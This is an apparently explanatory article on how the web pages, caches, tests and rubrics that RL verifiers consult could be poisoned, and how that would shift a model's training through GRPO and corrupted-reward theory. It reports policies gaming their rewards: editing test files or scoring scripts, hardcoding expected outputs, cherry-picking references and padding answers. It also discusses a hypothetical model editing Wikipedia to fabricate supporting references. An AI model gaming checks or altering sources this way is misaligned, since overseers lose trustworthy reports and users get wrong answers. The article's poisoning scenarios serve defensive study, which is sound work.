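# Attacks on the external sources that tool-using reward models and verifiers consult

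## Rewards, verifiers and the outside sources they consult

After training large language models to predict text, developers refine them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a growing range of tasks, the program cannot score the attempt without running a web search, looking through a store of documents, executing a test suite or calling a proof checker. Someone who can change the results it gets back can therefore influence the score, and perhaps the trained model. The attacker only needs to alter the material used to judge whether an answer is right, whereas the better-known attack of poisoning training text requires writing something that the model learns to imitate.

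### The training loop

Suppose a developer is training a model to answer factual questions, and one of the questions asks for the date of the Treaty of Versailles. The parties signed it on 28 June 1919. (It came into force only on 10 January 1920, so the question is less tidy than it looks.)

The developer's system sends this prompt to the model being trained, called the policy, which makes several independent attempts at it. Each complete attempt, including any searches or other tool calls, is a rollout. A scoring program gives each rollout a number, the reward. The system then updates the policy's weights to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and moves on to the next prompt.

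Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises the training cycle as sampling answers, taking gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeating on the same data. He finds it remarkable that the gains carry over to questions the model has never seen. If errors learned from a corrupted reward carry over in the same way, they could affect the model's answers well beyond the questions that were wrongly rewarded.

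Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes generating over 100 million rollouts from nearly a million tasks in four weeks, using about 10,500 GPUs. People can read only a small fraction of these rollouts, so most of the supervision has to come from automatic scores.

A common rule for turning rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024); Reflection AI used a variant. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. Take the rollout's reward, subtract the average reward of the group, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the rollout's advantage:

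Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here n is the number of rollouts in the group, rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the treaty question. Two give 28 June 1919 and earn 1, and the other six give wrong dates and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the basic version, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so a rollout that reaches the right date through bad reasoning reinforces that reasoning too. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes it for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

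If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whether or not that reward was correct. The formula also contains only the rewards, with no information about why a rollout scored 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the scoring program accepts.

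### Verifiers and their errors

In older training methods, the score came from a reward model, which learns from human preferences to rate outputs for qualities such as clarity and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check wherever one exists. The program or model that does the checking is called a verifier, and the reward it gives is often 1 or 0.

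Verifiers make mistakes in both directions. A false negative withholds the reward from a right answer: a crude text-matching program with "28 June 1919" on file may reject "June 28th, 1919". A false positive rewards a wrong answer, as when a lenient judge model accepts a reply that lists four candidate dates with the right one among them. (Reflection AI guards against that trick in its web-search tasks. An answer that does not match the reference exactly scores zero if it runs longer than 150 characters or 4.5 times the reference, whichever is greater.) Gupta and Joshi define the two rates as conditional probabilities:

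- false positive rate = P(reward is 1, given that the output is wrong)
- false negative rate = P(reward is 0, given that the output is right)

The same verifier can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Reflection AI started its maths checking from an open-source library and found that the library rejected correct answers in unfamiliar notation, such as sqrt(13) in plain text, and accepted some wrong answers because of a fault in how it parsed expressions. The company's engineers patched both problems.

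Some false positives are random. Others are exploitable because they depend on something in the output, such as a stock phrase. A policy that produces such a trigger often enough for training to reinforce it will learn to produce it more. The triggers can be very simple. Gupta and Joshi cite judge models that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

### Why verifiers consult outside sources

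A stored answer is enough to check the treaty's date, but not a page about the treaty. Such a page contains dozens of claims, no reference text covers them all, and a judge model without outside sources may share the policy's misconceptions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cite this last risk in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* as their reason for not relying on an unaided judge. Their reward program splits each response into claims and checks them against Google Search results during training.

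A verifier can use a store of documents instead of live search. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if a judge model finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The documents come from a snapshot, a fixed copy of web documents collected before training began.

Verifiers for programming tasks usually execute the code. In Lambert's example, the verifier runs a Fibonacci function on three inputs with known outputs and gives a reward of 1 if all three match. Execution also helps a judge model do arithmetic. Reflection AI found that judges were inconsistent about accepting 351 cm/s, or the slightly more precise 3.51 m/s, when the reference answer was 3.5 m/s. The company rewrote its questions to specify the units and precision. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) instead gives the judge executable tools for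 unit-consistent calculations and numerical tolerances.

Mathematical proofs have the strictest check. Lean is a system for writing proofs that a computer can verify. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes its two main parts as a trusted kernel, which checks the finished proof, and mathlib, a large library of definitions and lemmas that proofs can use. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) scores a proof 1 if it passes Lean and 0 otherwise, and adds a finer score for individual steps.

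The web pages, cached documents, tests, installed packages and libraries in these examples are all external sources, meaning things outside the verifier's own weights or code that help decide the reward. The verifier doesn't have to consult them live. A developer might copy the treaty's date from an online encyclopedia when writing the task, months before training, or cache the encyclopedia page, or have the verifier look up the page for every rollout. In the first two cases, vandalism affects the reward only if it is on the page when the developer copies the date or caches the page. In the third, it takes effect immediately and stops affecting new lookups as soon as someone removes it.

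A false web page can corrupt the reward only if it reaches the verifier, or the person or program that wrote the reference answer. In Reflection AI's web-search tasks, the policy searches the internet, but the verifier only compares its final answer with a stored reference. A false page can mislead the policy there, but it doesn't change how the answer is scored. A policy that believed the page would lose the reward, so training would, if anything, teach it to trust such pages less.

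### Who might change a source

An outsider without access to the developer's systems can alter only the material the developer later collects, though that may be a lot. Reflection AI built some of its science questions from online forums such as the Physics, Chemistry and Biology sites of StackExchange. A model rewrote each post as a question with a short answer and took the reference answer from the replies. This design suggests that a malicious reply could also become a reference answer. Reflection AI did have a model solve each rewritten question several times, and if the solutions agreed with each other but not with the reference, it treated that as a sign that the reference was wrong. This check should catch a planted error in textbook physics, but it would probably be less effective for an obscure fact that the solving model does not know.

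Suppliers can affect the reward more directly. They provide datasets, software packages and, increasingly, complete training environments that bundle the task, the machine set-up and the verifier. Reflection AI collected several million tasks from open-source repositories, commercial vendors and its own generators, then filtered them. A supplier who wanted a particular false answer to score 1 could write the verifier to accept it. Careless mistakes are more likely than deliberate attacks, and the filters are mainly meant to catch those mistakes. For instance, they remove questions on which a weak model beats a strong one, because the stored answer to such a question is often wrong.

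The policy itself is the third party, and again no malice is required. Training favours whatever earns reward, including altering test files if that earns reward. Reflection AI warns that a model may modify tests, write the expected outputs directly into its code, or exploit weaknesses in the harness (the code, files and machine set-up that run the policy's work and report a score). The company also kept revising its judge's criteria during the run as the model discovered new tricks. Even where the policy cannot alter the harness, it supplies much of what the verifier reads. If it answers the treaty question with a link to a supporting page, for example, it has chosen the evidence for its own answer. Material that the policy wrote, chose or can alter is policy-controlled input, and there is less reason to trust it than an independent source.

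### Four failures that look alike

In each of the following cases, a rollout earns a reward it should not have, and a developer who sees only the scores could not tell the cases apart.

If the encyclopedia gives 28 July 1919 because an editor slipped, the error is accidental and where it falls is a matter of chance. Such errors are common. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming test. Sources also become wrong when they aren't updated. For example, the number of states that have ratified a treaty changes with the next ratification. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) says more generally that the web's constant change makes it hard to keep rubrics (written lists of criteria for a judge model) stable.

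Now suppose somebody typed 28 July on purpose, which is source poisoning. The page would read the same, and a verifier that consults it would return the same reward. But an attacker can choose the question that matters, plant the same falsehood on other pages so that cross-checking seems to confirm it, and adapt when a defence appears. Error rates from ordinary data are therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

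Harness tampering changes the files used for scoring and leaves the encyclopedia untouched. A policy that can write files in its environment finds the stored answer and replaces it with the date it gave, or edits the scoring script to print 1. Moving the verifier to a machine the policy cannot reach would help here, but better sources would not. Reflection AI at first ran the policy and verifier for its terminal tasks in the same environment, then separated them because the shared version was not robust to this sort of cheating.

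In the last case, the verifier checks the wrong goal, even though its source is truthful and nobody has tampered with it. A user wants to know when the treaty took effect, but the developer's question specifies only "the date", and the reference answer is 28 June 1919. The policy gives that date, which is when the treaty was signed, and the source confirms it, so the user gets the wrong answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a clearer example in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then added a long run of accurate statements about immigration law, each of which counted in its favour. Lean has the same gap in principle. Gupta and Joshi explain that its kernel can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement captures the intended problem.

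Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the designer intended. The term covers harness tampering and also the recital of immigration law, where the policy broke nothing. A policy that learns to repeat a poisoned date is harder to classify, because it does exactly what earns reward and cannot detect that the reward has changed.

### From a changed source to a changed model

For an attack on a source to alter a model, four things have to happen in order:

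1. Somebody, or the policy, changes a source on which the verifier depends.
2. The verifier returns the wrong verdict as a result.
3. The wrong reward reaches a training update.
4. The update changes what the model does afterwards.

The attack in the treaty example can fail at every step. Another editor may restore the page within minutes, before any verifier reads it. The verifier may read five other pages that give the right date, or a judge model may rely on its own memory instead of the page. A filter may discard the question, or a second judge may cancel the reward (Reflection AI runs one on software rollouts that have already passed their tests). If the policy already answers 28 June every time, all its rollouts are marked wrong against the false date, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the attack. It can learn the false date only if it produces that date at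 least occasionally.

Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for the next. Showing that an outsider can edit a web page does not show that the edit would mislead a judge model, and a judge misled in a one-off test may never pass the error on to a model in training. The later links also take more resources to study, since they require training a model and not just querying one. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found audits of the verifiers for long, tool-using tasks but no study that trained a model against those verifiers.

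## What published search-based reward designs leave open to change

A published design shows which outside texts feed into the reward, who could alter them, and for how long, but it cannot show that an alteration would succeed. The designs below were meant to make models more accurate, not to attack them, so the exposures described here are inferences from how the systems work unless an experiment or an observed training run is mentioned.

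### References chosen by the policy

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model searched Bing, followed links, quoted passages from the pages it visited, and wrote an answer from those quotations. Human labellers compared pairs of answers with their references. The researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which read a question, an answer and its references and returned a single score.

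That reward model received only the web passages that the policy quoted and did no searching of its own. If an outsider published a convincing false page, the policy might therefore find it, quote it, and earn a good score for an answer that looked well supported. The browser had live web access throughout training, so the outsider could have published the page at any time.

The policy could also mislead the reward model without any false pages, by leaving out pages that contradicted its answer. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that labellers would find convincing, and they saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. On questions written to elicit common misconceptions, the model sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. In one case it answered that a wish can come true by the power of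 thought.

Their best-known warning is that a model could change the web instead of selecting from it. If the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference. Even if human demonstrators never showed it how, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model stumbled on it.

This was a thought experiment. Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low, because the browser could only send searches and follow existing links, and the model was far too weak to get around that limit. A read-only browser still offers some protection to any system that uses one. But the point about weakness applied to a 2021 model, and the team did not expect it to last. They wanted the burden of proof for web access to rise with a model's capabilities, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative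 behaviour early.

WebGPT's best version generated 64 answers and used the reward model to pick one, with no reinforcement learning. A successful attack on the reward model would have made it pick a bad answer but would not have changed the policy's weights.

### Reward models that search for themselves

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes Themis, a reward model that can use a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Google and Wikipedia. Themis reads a question and an answer, decides whether to call a tool, reads the result, reasons about it in words and outputs a score. This suggests that anyone who controls one of those services, or a page that the search returns, could change the tool's result during scoring. The policy also has some influence, because its answer affects what Themis looks up.

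Li and colleagues measured how often Themis scored the better of two answers higher. When trained on all the tools together, it did so 93.3% of the time across eight kinds of task, compared with 75.6% for the same underlying model without tools. Themis did worse only on the Google questions, where it got 64.9% right and the model without tools got 72.4%. When trained on the Google questions alone, Themis was ahead, 76.1% to 65.1%. So search can make a reward model less accurate even when nobody is attacking it.

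*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the search tools but does not use the live web. Its reward model compares two long answers after searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of scientific preprints and an index of medical papers. The Wikipedia copy is unaffected by vandalism today, but it also lacks any correction made since 2018. If one of the collections contained a false paper when it was indexed, that paper would stay there.

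This reward model is also exposed, less obviously, through its training data. Hu and colleagues had a language model answer each question twice, once with a source document and once without, and automatically labelled the answer written with the document as the better one. If a document were false, that label would teach the reward model to prefer the false answer.

They also used the finished reward model to choose the better and worse answers in an existing dataset, rather than to score rollouts during training. A second model then learned from those fixed pairs. This limits the damage, partly because a developer can inspect the pairs before training starts. Training on the pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three benchmarks from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when a reward model without search chose the pairs. The average difference between the two reward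 models is small, but an attacker would probably care about a single topic.

### Checking answers against a frozen cache

Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary retrieval-augmented reward scores rollouts during training, but uses pages collected beforehand. They took user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose replies contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google with the reference reply as the query and downloaded up to ten of the resulting pages, dropping the prompt if they got fewer than three. The verifier used only these pages as evidence for that prompt.

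During training, a program ranks passages from the cached pages by their similarity to the policy's response. It uses BM25, a standard formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The eight highest-ranked passages, each up to 512 tokens long, go to the verifier with the prompt and the response. The verifier is another language model, Qwen3-32B, and looks only for contradictions.

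Freezing the pages excludes later edits, so even a policy that could edit Wikipedia would gain nothing by doing so. Every rollout for a prompt uses the same cache, which the developer can search for problems before paying for training.

A falsehood in the downloaded pages stays there for the whole training run, which makes up to four passes over the data. An attacker would need to guess which pages Google would return for each prompt, which is easier when the prompts come from a public dataset. The search query is also a weak point. It uses the text of the reference reply, which appears to be the chatbot's original one. If that reply was wrong, the search may favour pages that repeat the mistake.

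The policy cannot edit the cache, but the wording of its answer affects which eight passages the verifier reads. A false claim phrased in unusual words might not retrieve the passage that refutes it. If a long answer covers many subjects, the eight passages have to cover all of them. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not test either case.

The verifier's instructions contain a more deliberate gap. A response can score 1 even if it includes information absent from the documents, as long as nothing in them contradicts it. An invented detail about an obscure person will therefore pass if no retrieved passage mentions the matter. The rule exists because retrieval often misses things, and a verifier that requires support for every claim would penalize true statements whenever the search fails. The rule also lets the policy earn the reward by saying it doesn't know.

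The policy does not seem to have exploited this gap much. The team's evaluation of long answers was stricter than the reward because it counted a claim as wrong unless retrieved evidence supported it. A policy that had learned to pad its answers with uncheckable inventions should have done badly on this evaluation. Instead, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

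The contradiction rule also affects what a poisoned page could achieve. Suppose that most of the cached pages about the Treaty of Versailles give 28 June 1919, one vandalised page gives 28 July, and the verifier sees both dates. If it follows its instructions literally, it fails an answer that gives either date, because each contradicts a retrieved passage, but it passes "In 1919" and "I don't know". The policy would then learn to be vague about the date rather than to state the wrong one. A capable verifier might instead accept the majority date, in which case the attack would have no effect. The attacker could get the wrong date rewarded only if no retrieved passage contradicted it, which is more plausible for subjects that few pages discuss.

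A reward that requires supporting evidence would fail differently. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, bases its claim-by-claim check on VeriScore, a method for measuring factual accuracy. Used as a reward, VeriScore rises with the share of claims that the evidence supports. One false page could supply the support for a false date, particularly if the retrieval step ranked it above accurate pages. Because the training used live search, a page planted halfway through could have affected the rewards from then on.

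These rewards can change a model. The table gives the hallucination rates that Chen, Asai and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the rate is the percentage of claims that were wrong, and for short answers, it is the percentage of answers that were wrong. Each figure is an average over two benchmarks.

| Training reward | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 |
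| Judge model without sources | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 37.5 | 27.6 |

On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, largely because the model now declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. When the team made it guess, it was as accurate as before. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. (The abstract describes these drops as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but they are percentage points.)

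The evaluation used different models and its own retrieval, so the policy had not merely learned to score well with one verifier. Training with the judge that had no sources made long answers slightly worse, which explains why developers accept the exposure. With unpoisoned pages, a reward based on cached web text reached the training updates and greatly changed the model's behaviour, so the last two steps of the chain work. The experiments did not include a poisoned cache.

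### Marking schemes written from search results

Long research reports are harder to check because a good one has to be thorough and relevant as well as accurate. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write such reports with citations. They used search to write the rubrics for scoring the reports. Outside text therefore affects the reward one step earlier than in a fact-checker, by shaping the criteria.

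For most prompts, a language model reads the top results of a search on the question itself before training and writes a set of criteria that remain in force for the whole run. About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 prompts came with ready-made rubrics instead. During training, the policy makes eight attempts at each prompt, searching the live web and scientific papers as it goes. The rubric writer then reads all eight attempts, including the search results they contain, and adds criteria that reward strengths or newly found knowledge and penalize bad habits.

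A judge model marks each answer against each criterion, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is

S(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ J(rₖ, y) / (sum of the positive wₖ)

where x is the question, y the answer, rₖ the k-th criterion, wₖ its weight and J the judge's mark. Suppose the treaty question has five criteria of equal weight, and one of them, copied from a vandalised page, requires the answer to give 28 July. An accurate report can then score at most 0.8, while a report with the wrong date can score 1. GRPO would push the policy towards the wrong date.

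The judge would probably not prevent this. Its prompt contains the question, the answer, the criterion and an instruction to assess only the specified aspect, but no evidence. The judge model's training data might have included the right date, but the prompt gives no instruction to check the answer against it.

Criteria in rubrics written from search results are also more likely to make factual claims, which could be false. Shao and colleagues counted the criteria that assert something specific, such as which benchmarks an answer should mention, rather than name a topic to discuss. The share was 22% for rubrics written from a model's memory, 56% for those based on the initial search and 52% for those added during training. A search-equipped model checked these assertions and gave the three groups factuality scores of 0.94, 0.97 and 1.00. These scores are less reassuring about planted errors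 than ordinary ones, because the checking model could find the same planted page that misled the rubric writer. It also did not penalize assertions it could not verify.

An outsider whose page ranks well during the initial search could put a false criterion into the permanent set. The full run made about 14.5 passes over the data, with eight attempts each time, so that criterion would help score roughly 116 rollouts. A page that appears later could still get in through the policy's own searches during the 70 days of training.

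The later route removes the protection that stored reference answers gave Reflection AI's web-search tasks. In DR Tulu, the same false page can mislead the policy and then the rubric writer, which receives the search results from the policy's rollout. The policy would then be rewarded for its error.

DR Tulu prunes its rubrics according to how much scores vary, without checking whether the criteria are true. It discards any added criterion on which all eight answers score the same, and keeps up to five of the rest, preferring those whose scores vary most. This makes sense for training, since a criterion that every answer meets provides no training signal. But a false criterion would also rank well if some attempts had found the planted page and others had not. The permanent criteria are never pruned.

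The policy also influences the rubrics used to grade it, because it chooses the searches and the rubric writer reads its answers. If several attempts invented the same impressive detail, the rubric writer might mistake it for new knowledge and start requiring it. The risk would be greater in a cheaper variant that Shao and colleagues tried, in which Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics from the final answers alone, without the search results. That variant still improved the model by 4.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 with the stronger GPT models, so a developer on a budget could realistically use it.

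A separate citation reward checks whether the cited text supports each claim and whether it is relevant. The system combines the two marks into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high, and averages it over the claims:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that point to real search results

The evidence is snippets that the policy itself retrieved, so a faithful quotation from a false page would get the full score. This reward was active for only about a third of the run, the first 650 steps and the last 650 or so. The team switched it off to save time, which did no harm at first, but citation quality later declined and they turned it back on.

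Live search results also change when nobody interferes with them. Shao and colleagues repeated 100 Google queries and found that an average of 7.67 of the top ten results stayed the same when the repeat was almost immediate, and 6.01 when it came a week later. An attacker therefore cannot count on a planted page appearing, and without a log, a developer who later investigates a strange criterion may not be able to find the page behind it.

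During the run, the team accidentally ran out of credit with its search provider, and for some time every search returned an error. The reward dropped, but the model kept improving over the longer term and was significantly better at step 1,900 than at step 1,000, just before the failure. This shows some tolerance of missing results, but not of false ones, which look normal and which the rubric writer would therefore use.

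Developers appear to get a modest benefit in return for this exposure. In a 500-step comparison, rubrics based on an initial search led to an average score of 56.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for rubrics from a model's memory. In a longer run, adding new criteria during training raised the score by up to two more points.

### Tricks the policies found

Most of the exposures so far are hypothetical, but the designers saw policies exploit these rewards. In the cases they reported, the policies found things that the reward failed to measure, and nobody had altered a source.

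When a reward measures only accuracy, the easiest way to score well is to say less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that using factuality scores directly as the reward produced less detailed and less relevant answers, and added separate terms for detail and relevance. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on VeriScore, their policy similarly wrote vague statements that were trivially true, or accurate ones that had little to do with the question. The policy's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

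Their binary reward held up better, at 53.9, but with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy collapsed into very short, uninformative answers that contained hardly anything to contradict. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without such a collapse, so the safe value probably depends on the model. The answers therefore stayed useful partly because of the penalty rather than the check against sources.

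The team also tried variants of the reward, and the policy exploited a weakness in each. When they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the policy added correct but less relevant statements. When they replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, it adopted the styles that the verifier happened to rate higher.

A policy can also exploit a reward for well-supported citations by copying retrieved text word for word, an example given by Shao and colleagues, since a copied sentence is perfectly supported by its source. They propose that the rubric writer detect the copying and add a negative criterion against it. They showed that this approach can work in a small experiment with a different fault. A policy trained on a single request for a survey article began to include irrelevant Python code, the rubric writer added a criterion against it, and the code became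 rarer. The method depends on the rubric writer recognising the behaviour as bad, and a plausible false date is much harder to recognise than irrelevant code.

Reward models can also learn shortcuts. Hu and colleagues rewarded theirs for choosing the right tool even when its final verdict was wrong, and it searched far too much. Giving the tool bonus only for correct verdicts solved the problem.

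The training reward can mislead a developer who is looking for such behaviour. Shao and colleagues compared two training runs, one starting from the original Qwen3-8B and the other from a version that had first learned to imitate good research sessions. The original model reached a higher training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suspect this was partly because it had learned to satisfy the particular judge used in training.

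## What theory says a corrupted reward does to learning

Suppose six of the policy's eight rollouts on the treaty question give the correct date, 28 June 1919, and two give 28 July. An uncorrupted verifier rewards only the six correct answers, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each false one about −1.73, so training makes the false date rarer.

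Now suppose an attacker has planted 28 July in the source, so the verifier accepts that date and rejects the true one. The mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation stays the same. Each false answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each true one has −0.58, so training pushes the policy towards the false date.

GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage. If only one of the eight rollouts gave the planted date, its advantage would be about +2.65, but if none did, every advantage would be zero. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same limit in a mathematical model of GRPO, where an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

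A real language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability, but the answer still has to turn up during training to be rewarded. If the policy gives the planted date 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has about an 8% chance of including it. Over the 116 or so rollouts that DR Tulu made per prompt, the chance would be about 69%. For an answer that the policy gives 0.1% of the time, these chances drop to 0.8% and 11%. An attacker would therefore do better to plant a common misconception than an arbitrary falsehood. But a policy that searches the web, as DR Tulu's does, could also pick up the answer from the planted page.

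### Random errors

Most verifier errors are not attacks, and the simplest theory treats them as random. Let FPR be the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. A right answer earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so raising or lowering every reward equally has no effect. It then divides by the standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a right answer minus that of a wrong one is J/σ. In the treaty example with an honest verifier, J is 1 and σ is 0.43, which gives a gap of 2.31 between the advantage of a wrong answer (−1.73) and that of a right one (+0.58). With the verdicts reversed, J is −1 and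 the gap is −2.31.

Rad and colleagues use this gap to calculate how p, the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer. When it is 0, the policy drifts without improving, and when it is below 0, wrong answers take over.

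As long as J stays above 0, random errors slow learning but do not change where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a verifier at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one, so a developer with a fixed budget may still finish with a worse model. When they trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately flipped rewards, the direction of learning also changed with the sign of J.

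The formula means that an attacker can turn the policy against the true date only by making the two error rates add up to more than 1. Fooling the verifier in one direction is not enough. If a planted page made the verifier accept both dates, FPR would be 1, FNR would be 0, and J would be 0. All eight rollouts would score 1 and the policy would learn nothing. The policy would also learn nothing if the verifier rejected both dates, as Chen, Asai and colleagues' contradiction check might when its pages disagree.

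This changes slightly if the policy also gives other wrong answers. Suppose four rollouts give the true date, two the planted date and two some other date, and the verifier accepts the first two kinds. The true and planted dates both have an advantage of +0.58, so both become more common and the other dates become less common. In Rad and colleagues' model, the accepted answer that was most common at the start then displaces the other accepted answers. A lenient verifier would therefore do lasting harm mainly where the policy already gave the false answer more often than the true one.

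The equation also predicts that an attack will start slowly if the policy rarely gives the false answer. When the verdicts are fully reversed, p rises at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, which is about 80 times greater when the policy gives the false answer 25% of the time than when it gives it 1% of the time. A penalty for drifting from the original model further limits the damage. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty and a negative J, p settles between its value in the original model and 1, so the false answer becomes more common but never takes over completely.

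### Why a good average can hide an attack

Rad and colleagues advise developers to estimate J early, because extra training will not fix a verifier whose J is 0 or less. This advice is sensible for noise but offers little protection against a targeted attack.

Take a verifier that is perfect on 99% of prompts and completely reversed on the other 1%. If right and wrong answers are spread evenly across the prompts, both error rates are 1%, and

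J = 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.98

The equation for p applies to each prompt separately, so that figure, though very good, doesn't describe the poisoned prompts. On those prompts J is −1, and the policy learns the wrong answers as fast as it would learn the right ones from a perfect verifier.

An attacker targeting a single topic would need far fewer than 1% of the prompts. Reflection AI trained on nearly a million tasks. If somebody had reversed the verdicts on 100 of them, J would have been 0.9998, and a random audit of 1,000 tasks would have had less than a 10% chance of including any of the reversed ones. A developer would have to check particular subjects or sources to find the problem.

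The theory of random errors assumes that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the answer is right. Poisoning breaks this assumption because the same false page can mislead the verifier about every rollout in a group. Ordinary verifiers break it too. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight rollouts, although some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompts.

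Exploitable errors break the assumption, and the problem gets worse during training. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 2% of the policy's wrong answers contain it at first. The false positive rate is then 2%, and J starts at 0.98 if there are no false negatives. On hard questions, the phrase is much easier to produce than the right answer. As the policy learns to use it, the false positive rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards 0, without any change to the judge. Rad and colleagues' equations allow error rates to vary over time, but their experiments kept them fixed. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a comparable theory for exploitable errors to be the largest gap in the subject.

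### What a learner can infer from rewards

Calculating J requires knowing which answers are right, but a policy in training has only the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked how well any learner could do in that position.

They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a learner that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. To this they added a corruption function. If R(s) is the true reward in state s, the learner observes

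R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

where C_s may leave the reward alone or change it to anything else. One of their examples is a boat-racing program that kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets and lost every race. The observed reward in the lagoon was high, and the true reward was zero.

Everitt and colleagues first show that no learner can guarantee good performance if the reward can be corrupted in any way. They measure performance by regret, the true reward a learner loses compared with the best policy in the same world, and prove that every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s) in the mirror world, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The learner cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it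 behaves identically in both, and its true reward averaged over the two is always half the maximum.

A policy that earns 1 for answering 28 July is in this situation, because a correct date and a poisoned source can produce the same reward.

Real corruption has limits, so they next assumed that only a few states were corrupt, that the learner could move freely between states and that high true rewards were plentiful. Even then, an ordinary learner can do almost as badly as possible, because it looks for the highest observed reward, which may be in a corrupt state. If 100 states might be corrupt but only two are, its long-run loss can be 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. A learner designed to account for corruption by estimating the true rewards can do just as badly, because it has no evidence about which states are corrupt.

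This result is much more pessimistic than Rad and colleagues', in which a 2% error rate hardly matters. The results differ because random errors are scattered, whereas Everitt and colleagues' learner can find a corrupt state and stay there. Language model training falls between the two. A policy cannot choose its prompts, so a poisoned treaty question cannot draw it away from the other questions. But a phrase that fools the judge on every prompt is more like the lagoon, because the policy can use it whatever the question.

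One remedy is to optimise less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among states with a high observed reward instead of always taking the one with the highest. If 100 states look good and two of them are corrupt, a random choice picks a corrupt one 2% of the time. This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

The other remedy is to give the learner better information. An ordinary learner finds out a state's reward only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence against a corrupt state's inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the learner can also find out about a state without being in it. Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt.

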